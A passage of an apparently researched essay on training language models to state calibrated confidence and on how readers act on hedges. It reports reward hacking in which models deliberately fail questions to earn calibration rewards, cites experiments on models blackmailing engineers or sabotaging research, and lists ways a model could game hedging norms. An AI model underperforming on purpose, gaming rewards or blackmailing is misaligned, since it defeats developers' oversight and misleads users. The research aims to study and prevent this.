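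Used alone as a reward, the Brier score has a serious flaw. A model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a right answer:

reward = z − (q − z)²

The average reward is p² − (q − p)². To maximize it, the model has to choose the answer most likely to be right (the highest p) and state that answer's true chance of being right (q = p).

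This formula can also set how far apart the outcomes in OpenAI's ranking should be, which the ranking leaves out. Suppose a developer decides that a plain statement should mean 95% confidence and "I think" should mean 60%, and treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. A plain right answer then scores about 1.00, a hedged right answer 0.84, "I don't know" 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.36 and a plain wrong answer −0.90, which is the same order as OpenAI's. The model should say "I don't know" when its confidence is below 30%, hedge from 30% to 77.5% and make a plain statement above that. Each threshold is halfway between two neighboring confidence levels, so the developer only has to decide how much confidence each kind of wording expresses.

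### What the Brier reward did in training

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. The table compares it with a version rewarded only for right answers, both alone and with a second model trained to predict that version's errors. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

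| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

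The version rewarded only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated this calibration error and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell by less than a point. The adjusted reward that Leng and colleagues used in RLHF brought stated confidence closer to accuracy but left AUROC unchanged, probably because it relied on a reward model's score for each answer, whereas the Brier reward used the correct answer.

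Asking a model to think about its uncertainty improved its calibration much less than rewarding it for being calibrated. Prompting the version rewarded only for right answers to analyze its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the Brier-trained version to skip the analysis raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

In a second experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, the Brier reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy stayed at about 73%. Fine-tuning the model on examples of uncertainty analysis before this training lowered ECE slightly further, to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Calibration transferred only partly to new subjects. ECE on the six other datasets was 0.21, half the untrained model's, but the stated percentages were still off by about 20 points on average.

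### Rewards that make a model fail on purpose

Doubling the weight on the Brier term makes the average reward for an honest answer p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model gets a higher average reward by giving one on every question it is more likely than not to get wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct under different rewards and measured its accuracy. HotpotQA here is again a version with missing paragraphs, and DeepMath is a set of difficult math problems.

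| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Right answers and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Right answers and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right answers and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

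The model trained with the double Brier score lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. It had stopped trying to answer questions it could have got right. Someone who measured only abstentions and calibration error might mistake this for humility, so a developer who rewards calibration has to track accuracy too.

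The formula shows when a model has an incentive to fail, but not whether training will lead it to do so. On BigMath, another mathematics set, accuracy on the hardest problems was 31.9% with the double Brier score and 32.3% with the reward for right answers only. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

They also connect these rewards to the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a model gets the same question many times, each time with a different threshold, stating a confidence of 70% amounts to answering under every threshold below 70% and abstaining under the rest. Averaging the scores gives a single reward for stated confidence. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold t, the average is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues used. With equal weights, a right answer with stated confidence q earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q).

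Both rewards are proper, but they penalize small mistakes in confidence differently. Under the Brier reward, a model that is 50% sure loses 0.04 points on average by stating either 70% or 30%. Under the equal-weight reward, it loses 0.055 by stating 70% and 0.032 by stating 30%, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly does better to state too little confidence than too much. Across three small models, Tan and colleagues found that rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less of it. The exception was one model on DeepMath, where badly formatted answers interfered with the results. A developer who wants more caution about medicines than about films could use a reward that punishes overconfidence more heavily for the medical questions.

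### Training the confidence but not the answer

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to train only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence from 0 to 10. They treated each answer as fixed and rewarded only the confidence. The reward was the logarithm of the confidence if the answer was right, and the logarithm of one minus the confidence if it was wrong.

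The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. When the confidence stated in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, the logarithmic penalty rises from 2.3 to 4.6, but the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. At 100% the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so the researchers capped it.

Before training, the model had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59 on TriviaQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their reward substantially improved calibration and that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. They also tested the two methods by Leng and colleagues, which use preference data instead of correct answers. These gave ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, close to the 0.35 before training.

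### Models that rarely state low confidence

Even a proper reward can't teach a model to use confidence levels it never tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three open models' answers to mathematics problems. The models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they gave high confidence for wrong answers too.

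Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for what it writes. If it writes "95%" nearly every time, it gets almost no evidence that "30%" would have earned more on a hard question. The researchers prove that the push toward or away from a confidence level shrinks in proportion to how often the model states that level. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

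Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question and record the share that are right.
2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result, which counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
3. Choose equal numbers of answers for each target, so that low and middling confidence appear as often as high confidence.
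4. Train the model to state the target after every answer, but to imitate the reasoning only of right answers.

For example, if 20 of the 50 answers are right, the share is 0.4. Right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the targets still average 0.4.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly of general questions. The logarithmic reward is the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues.

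| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| Brier reward | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.169 | 0.81 | 0.240 | 0.70 |
| CalibSFT, then logarithmic reward | 0.143 | 0.87 | 0.189 | 0.74 |

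CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study, and average accuracy rose slightly. On unfamiliar subjects, CalibSFT alone lowered the model's confidence without making it more informative. ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.26, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. Imitating good examples of doubt made the model doubt more, but it got better at telling which of its answers to doubt only when it was rewarded for judging them correctly.

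Wang and colleagues also replaced percentages with the words "low", "medium" and "high", which is closer to how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to express uncertainty. With CalibSFT and the Brier reward, the words reached an AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics, compared with 0.86 for percentages. Most of the benefit remained, even though three words can't express differences as fine as 101 percentages can. The model had to attach one of these labels to every answer, so the experiment didn't test whether it would write "I think" unprompted in the right places.

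### Where there is no answer key

All these rewards require marking each answer right or wrong. Damani and colleagues used a program that compares answers for mathematics and required an exact match for HotpotQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted a trivia answer if its words overlapped enough with those of a listed answer. Marking errors also affect the confidence a model learns to state. If a program wrongly rejects one in ten right answers, a model that is always right earns the highest reward by stating 90% confidence.

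Some professional questions have known answers that can be used to score a model. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) applied the logarithmic reward to hospital records covering four abdominal diseases, with the recorded diagnosis as the right answer. The model states a hypothesis and its confidence after each test result, and a second component uses both to decide whether to order another test. But a recorded diagnosis can't show whether a doctor should mention a remote possibility to the patient.

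A request for advice, a summary or an explanation usually has no single right answer, and a long reply may contain twenty claims, two of them false. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, but they cite one method that attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether a judge considers the sentence true. This method depends on the judge, and AI judges are biased against hedges.

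Tan and colleagues leave open which behavior to reward when a question lacks necessary information. If a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog without mentioning its weight, a model could reply "there isn't enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess a dose with nearly 0% confidence. In the HotpotQA experiments, the grader accepted only the original answer even when the needed paragraphs were missing, so a model earned more for a lucky guess than for saying that information was missing. The Brier reward also does not depend on the consequences of a mistake.

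### Training on the text of a specification

A written norm can cover cases that have no answer key, and developers can train models on the text itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in Anthropic's training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with this kind of training at Anthropic. The experiments mainly aimed to stop models from blackmailing engineers or sabotaging research in fictional dilemmas.

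The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, but its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate just as much and improved behavior more in a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

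These tests measure whether a model does something harmful, not whether it hedges appropriately or accurately estimates its chance of being right. In the result most relevant to admitting ignorance, models trained on documents about the constitution did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination than models trained on chats. The researchers made the chats by rewriting the documents as conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers.

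Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model trained to state facts it doesn't yet know may learn the facts, but may also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. If they are right, the example answers that raters write could cause a similar problem. When a rater looks up an obscure fact and states it correctly and without hedging, a model that doesn't know the fact may learn to bluff.

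A specification can explain when a doubt is serious enough to mention, but a model can learn how often its own answers on a subject are right only from having them scored. The researchers also warn that a model may memorize the constitution without taking on its values. For calibration, a developer can check for this by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on questions it hasn't seen in training.

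## How readers act on hedges and plain statements

A reward can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but readers benefit only if the wording changes what they do. In several experiments, researchers measured how hedges affected whether people accepted an AI's answers.

### Readers treat plain statements as confident

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about little-known capitals, such as Palau's, along with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, like "I think it's". For each question, they chose to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They never saw an answer, so they had to decide mostly from the wording.

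Participants relied on nearly 90% of answers that expressed certainty, and on nearly 90% of those with plain openings such as "The answer is". They looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. A model that doesn't express its uncertainty therefore conveys about as much confidence as one that claims to be certain.

The researchers then ran three games of 50 rounds, with 25 new players in each. Players now saw Marvin's full answer and got feedback after every round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead earned nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

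In the calibrated game, Marvin used strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the other two games, five of the first 20 answers broke this pattern.

| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five confident errors | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with needless hedges | 66% | 98% |

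Needless hedges did more damage at first, but players recovered from them completely. After confident errors, players never fully regained their trust in Marvin's wording, and they became somewhat more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since players lost a point when they trusted a confident error but only missed gaining one when they looked up a hedged right answer.

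The groups were small, every question was about a capital city, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants. Marvin's hedges were also far more reliable than real ones. At the error rates that Sadi and colleagues measured, accepting an unhedged answer under Marvin's scoring would gain about 0.2 points on average, and accepting a hedged one would lose about 0.3. Readers would still benefit from accepting only unhedged answers, but many of those answers would be wrong.

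### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on more consequential questions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

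| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |

The group with first-person hedges differed significantly from the group without hedges on all three measures, while the group with impersonal hedges didn't differ significantly from it on any. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" leads to better decisions than "It's not clear".

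The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so participants couldn't use them to pick out the errors. The group that saw first-person hedges was about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. That caution helped because the AI was wrong so often. With a more accurate system, random hedges would mostly lead people to doubt correct answers.

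An exploratory analysis lets us estimate roughly when a hedge improves accuracy. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. The 11.7-point loss and the 15.2-point gain balance when the AI's chance of error is 11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2), or about 43%. For first-person hedges, the loss was 3.0 points and the gain 8.4, so they would help above an error rate of about 26%. These estimates are too noisy to use as thresholds, and they leave out the time people spend checking and the harm a wrong answer can do. But they show that a hedge can make people more careful and still lower their accuracy if the answer is probably right.

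Participants also interpreted the two hedges differently. The first-person group more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limits (20.7% against 7.4%), while the impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). A few people in these groups suspected motives such as avoiding liability. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design advice based on this experiment, presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

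### Marking the doubtful part

OpenAI's examples favor hedges that identify the particular assumption or source in doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps readers. The 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

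None of the uncertainty displays made participants significantly more accurate. Shading on words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step made participants check less. They clicked links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores for each step let people judge the answer without consulting other sources. That would save time if the scores were accurate, but the researchers suspect that overconfident scores were one reason accuracy didn't improve. The displays used numbers and colors, so a sentence naming a doubtful assumption might work differently. Still, a guideline can't assume that stating doubts more specifically will make readers check more.

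### What readers can't tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in language models' answers with the models' internal probabilities. In the first experiment, people read explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about their likely errors.

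In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence, with openings such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording. Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating only the answer and the confidence level. A long explanation after "I am not sure" may therefore restore some of the confidence that the hedge removed.

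Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This simulation used existing responses, so the researchers did not test a model that chose its own hedges this way.

Better judgments about the AI did not lead to more correct answers. Participants answering multiple-choice questions chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They were instructed to use their own knowledge and the model's reply, and most lacked expertise in the subjects. By contrast, players in Marvin's game could safely look an answer up, and participants in the study by Kim and colleagues could search the web. A hedge is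 more useful when the reader can act on it, which supports OpenAI's preference for pairing "I'm not sure" with a tool for finding the answer.

### How likely is "likely"?

Some of the best evidence on how differently people read words such as "likely" comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It defines its terms numerically. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means a probability below 33%.

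Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested these terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group received the sentences along with the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's ranges:

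| Term | Definitions in a separate table | Range beside the term |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

People in every sample understood the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than intended, so "very likely" sounded weaker to them than it should have. Printing the numerical range beside the term raised the average share of estimates that fell within it from 27% to 40%, though most still fell outside. It also made people's interpretations of the terms more similar across languages.

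Budescu attributes some of the mismatch to the IPCC's definitions, which give "very likely" and "very unlikely" much narrower ranges than in ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from how Americans said they used the words. These matched about 40% of the estimates from Australian and British readers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, one of the researchers also said that people let their own opinions influence their interpretations.

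A model specification could define "I think" as 60% confidence, and the developer could train a model to use it that way. But users who haven't read the specification would still interpret the phrase in their own way. The IPCC results suggest that even giving them the definition in a separate table wouldn't fix this. Putting a number beside the words would make them somewhat clearer, so OpenAI's rule that the model should give percentages only on request has a drawback.

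Numbers can be ambiguous too. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about confidence labels such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A sentence such as "there is about an 85% chance that this date is right" would rule out most of these readings.

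### Whether readers tune out frequent hedges

A common objection to hedging is that readers will stop noticing "I think" if they see it all the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) offers some indirect support. Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and when the researchers prompted GPT-4o to comment on its confidence, 59% of its comments in Japanese were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. Bilingual people then played a game like Marvin's in both of their languages, with 45 people for each language paired with English. Japanese–English bilinguals relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

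Rathi and colleagues conclude that hedges carry less weight in a language where they are common. But in Japanese, the same participants also relied more on strengtheners and on phrases of moderate certainty. They may therefore have been more willing to rely on any answer that includes a phrase about confidence, rather than being used to ignoring hedges in particular. Comparing languages also can't directly show how readers respond when one model hedges constantly in the same language.

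The calibrated game run by Zhou and colleagues is a more direct test, and frequent hedges kept their effect in it. About half of Marvin's answers contained a hedge, but players heeded hedges more as the game went on, relying on 7% of hedged answers in the early rounds and about 1% after 20 rounds. Five needless hedges didn't permanently weaken the effect either.

These results suggest that how well hedges mark errors matters more than how often they appear. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and a reader has time to check 25. If the model hedges every answer, the reader has good reason to ignore the hedges, since they don't help in choosing which answers to check, and will find five errors on average. If it hedges only 25 answers, of which 15 are wrong, the reader can check those and find 15 errors.

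Readers may like mild doubt even when it doesn't reflect how reliable an answer is. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) simulated AI help in the word-guessing game Codenames and found that expressing medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than expressing high or low uncertainty, however accurate the AI was. A model that sounded moderately unsure about everything might do well with such users, but its tone wouldn't help them find its mistakes.

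None of these experiments followed readers over weeks of ordinary use, when people seldom learn right away whether an answer was right. Records of real conversations can't easily fill this gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users write next but little about what users believe or later decide.

### Liking an answer and deciding well with it

In a larger experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and most versions included a sign of high or low confidence. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was correct.

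Before participants knew whether the chatbot's answers were right, they trusted right answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than wrong ones. Once they knew, the difference was 1.94 standard deviations. Signs of high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, about as much as being right did. Participants lost more trust in the chatbot after a wrong answer if it had seemed confident.

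A rater who compares answers without checking the facts is much like these participants before they learned the truth, so the rater's preference may depend as much on how confident an answer sounds as on whether it is right. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges led to more correct decisions than no hedges, but people were less keen to use the system that wrote them. A developer who chose the wording that users liked best would have picked the impersonal hedges, which didn't significantly improve decisions.

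A developer therefore can't tell from raters' preferences whether a norm on hedging helps readers. To find out, it could have people make decisions using answers written under different versions of the norm, let them look things up, and record how often they decide correctly and how long they take.

Readers take plain statements as confident, so a guideline has to cover when a model may leave out a hedge as well as when to add one. If raters penalize "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" when the model is guessing at Mauritania's capital, they should also penalize "It's Nouakchott", because both express confidence the model doesn't have.

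## Ways of writing the norm, compared

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together. The model is 85% sure that they can, and it is right about that often on such questions. It could give any of four replies:

- **Plain yes:** "Yes, you can take them together."
- **Hedged yes:** "Probably, but I'm not certain. A pharmacist can check it against your doses."
- **Abstention:** "I don't know whether they're safe together."
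- **Blanket disclaimer:** "Always consult a doctor before combining medicines."

A guideline on uncertainty can take at least seven forms, which don't all favor the same reply. The last column of the table shows how a model could score well under each form without helping the user.

| Form of the norm | What the rater should prefer | What the rater must know | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
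| General virtue ("be calibrated") | Hedged yes | How often the model is right on such questions | Attach the same mild doubt to every answer |
| Ranking of outcomes | Plain yes if the combination is safe, abstention if it isn't | Whether the combination is safe | Bluff, if confident errors cost little more than hedged ones |
| Effect on the user's decision | Hedged yes | The model's confidence, the possible harm and what the user would do | Add a warning to everything |
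| Numerical threshold | A yes if the threshold is 75%, abstention if it is 90% | The model's confidence, or the right answer and the penalty for errors | Overstate its confidence, if the rater relies on the stated figure |
| Fixed vocabulary | "Likely" or "very likely", depending on the scale | The probability behind the word | Use one broad term for most answers |
| Worked examples | The reply most like the approved one | Whether the new case resembles the example | Copy the approved wording where it doesn't fit |
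| Rubric for one domain | A reply that gives the reason for doubt and a next step | The medical facts and the patient's situation | Add a sentence for every likely criterion |

### A virtue that one answer can't show

A rater can't tell from one reply that the model was 85% sure. Even 100 similar answers would give only a rough figure, since a model that is right 85% of the time would usually get between 78 and 92 of them right. "Be calibrated" is therefore more useful to researchers who score many answers than to a rater who compares two. Its advantage is that it covers subjects that have no more specific rule.

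Researchers sometimes replace the virtue with something easier to count. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an audit in which an AI agent looks for topics on which a model states disputed claims as settled facts. A program gives a response 1 if it contains no hedging words and 0 otherwise. If "may" were on the program's list, it would count "You may take them together" as hedged, although that is a plain yes. A model could also get a 0 by adding "generally" to a false claim.

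### Rules about outcomes and consequences

To apply OpenAI's ranking, a rater needs to know whether the two medicines are safe together. In about 85 of 100 such cases they are, and the plain yes ranks above the hedged yes; in the other 15, the order is reversed. By the usual formula, a reward model that can't distinguish these cases would score the plain yes about 1.7 points higher. It would learn the same gap from an 85–15 split on a question about a film, because the comparisons don't include how much harm an error would do.

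A numerical threshold can account for harm through the penalty for errors. If a model is 85% sure of its answer, a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, then the threshold determines whether it should answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering earns 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 points on average and the model should answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering earns −0.50 points on average and the model should abstain. The rater only has to mark the answer right or wrong. But someone must choose the threshold, and a hedged yes gets the same score as a plain one.

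OpenAI's rule of thumb, to express doubt when doing so would or should change what the user does, gives the hedged yes a clearer role. If a call to a pharmacist would always catch the error, the hedge is worthwhile when 15% of the harm from a bad combination outweighs the effort of calling, which means the harm must be more than about seven times the effort. This is likely for medicines and unlikely for the year a film came out. However, the rater has to guess both the harm and the effort, and the effort depends on whether the user can reach a pharmacist at all.

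### Fixed vocabularies

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have tied words to probabilities for years. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the IPCC's scale. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has its own scale for the country's intelligence agencies, in a directive known as ICD 203. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts choose from seven bands, each with two equivalent terms. The scales often give different words for the same probability:

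| Probability | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely, or probable |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely, or highly probable |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain, or nearly certain |

The IPCC's "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so a model could use it for nearly all its answers without breaking the rule. ODNI's bands meet only at their edges, which makes it harder to rely on one term. Neither scale helps a rater who doesn't know how sure the model was.

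Both documents also separate the probability of a claim from the strength of the evidence for it. "It's very likely that you can take both" gives a probability, while "I have low confidence in this because I know of only one small study" describes the evidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, so by the same rule a model with no information about the two medicines shouldn't call the chances even.

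Other instructions in these documents would also apply to a chatbot. The IPCC lets its writers state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, if the evidence is overwhelming. It also asks them to consider giving the probabilities of both outcomes, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Similarly, a patient might decide differently if told there is "an 85% chance that it's safe" rather than "a 15% chance that it isn't". ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", which would rule out the blanket disclaimer.

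US intelligence agencies arrived at this approach slowly. In 1976, according to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with putting percentages on judgments in two of its main product lines. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs used confidence language without explaining it, according to a National Intelligence University paper. That estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and ODNI issued the first version of its directive in 2007.

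Analysts now receive annual training in the standards, but chatbot users get none. Tests of the IPCC's terms suggest that many users would misread a fixed vocabulary even if they had a table of definitions.

### Examples and unclear clauses

A developer could instead show raters the question about the two medicines, with the hedged yes marked good and the blanket disclaimer marked bad. Raters would know how to rate answers to that question, but they would have to decide for themselves whether the example also covers a medicine taken with alcohol. A model trained on it might start telling users to have a pharmacist check their doses even when the dose makes no difference. A second example, in which the user has already given the doses, would help show why the first reply mentioned them.

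Without such examples, careful readers can disagree about what a clause requires. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 400,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Three AI judges then read OpenAI's Model Spec and decided whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

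Some of the disagreements were about disclaimers. One user asked for a bank's formula for assessing loan applications. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's private formula and gave a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged this compliant, partly because the model had been open about what it didn't know. OpenAI's o3 judged it a violation because the model had neither said it wasn't a licensed financial professional nor told the user to consult one. In another case, Claude 4 Sonnet couldn't decide whether disclaimers made the response to a sensitive request safe enough.

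The same dispute could arise over the two medicines. One judge might accept "I don't know your doses" as an adequate warning, while another might insist on "I'm not a pharmacist". The user learns what could make the answer wrong only from the first. A clause that calls for "appropriate disclaimers" should therefore specify which kind.

A pass-or-fail test can also miss differences in quality. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed them all. They might pass both an abstention and a hedged yes about the medicines, although the hedged yes tells the user more.

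Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of edge cases. After checking the judges' disagreements, they attribute most of them to different interpretations of the Spec, not to oversights. But they designed the requests to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often about everyday conversations. OpenAI has also revised the Spec since then.

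### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, grades replies to health questions by criteria that physicians wrote or approved. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes how physicians also sorted some of the benchmark's questions into three categories of uncertainty. The categories are reducible uncertainty, where context is missing or the wording is ambiguous; irreducible uncertainty, where the medicine itself is unsettled; and no uncertainty.

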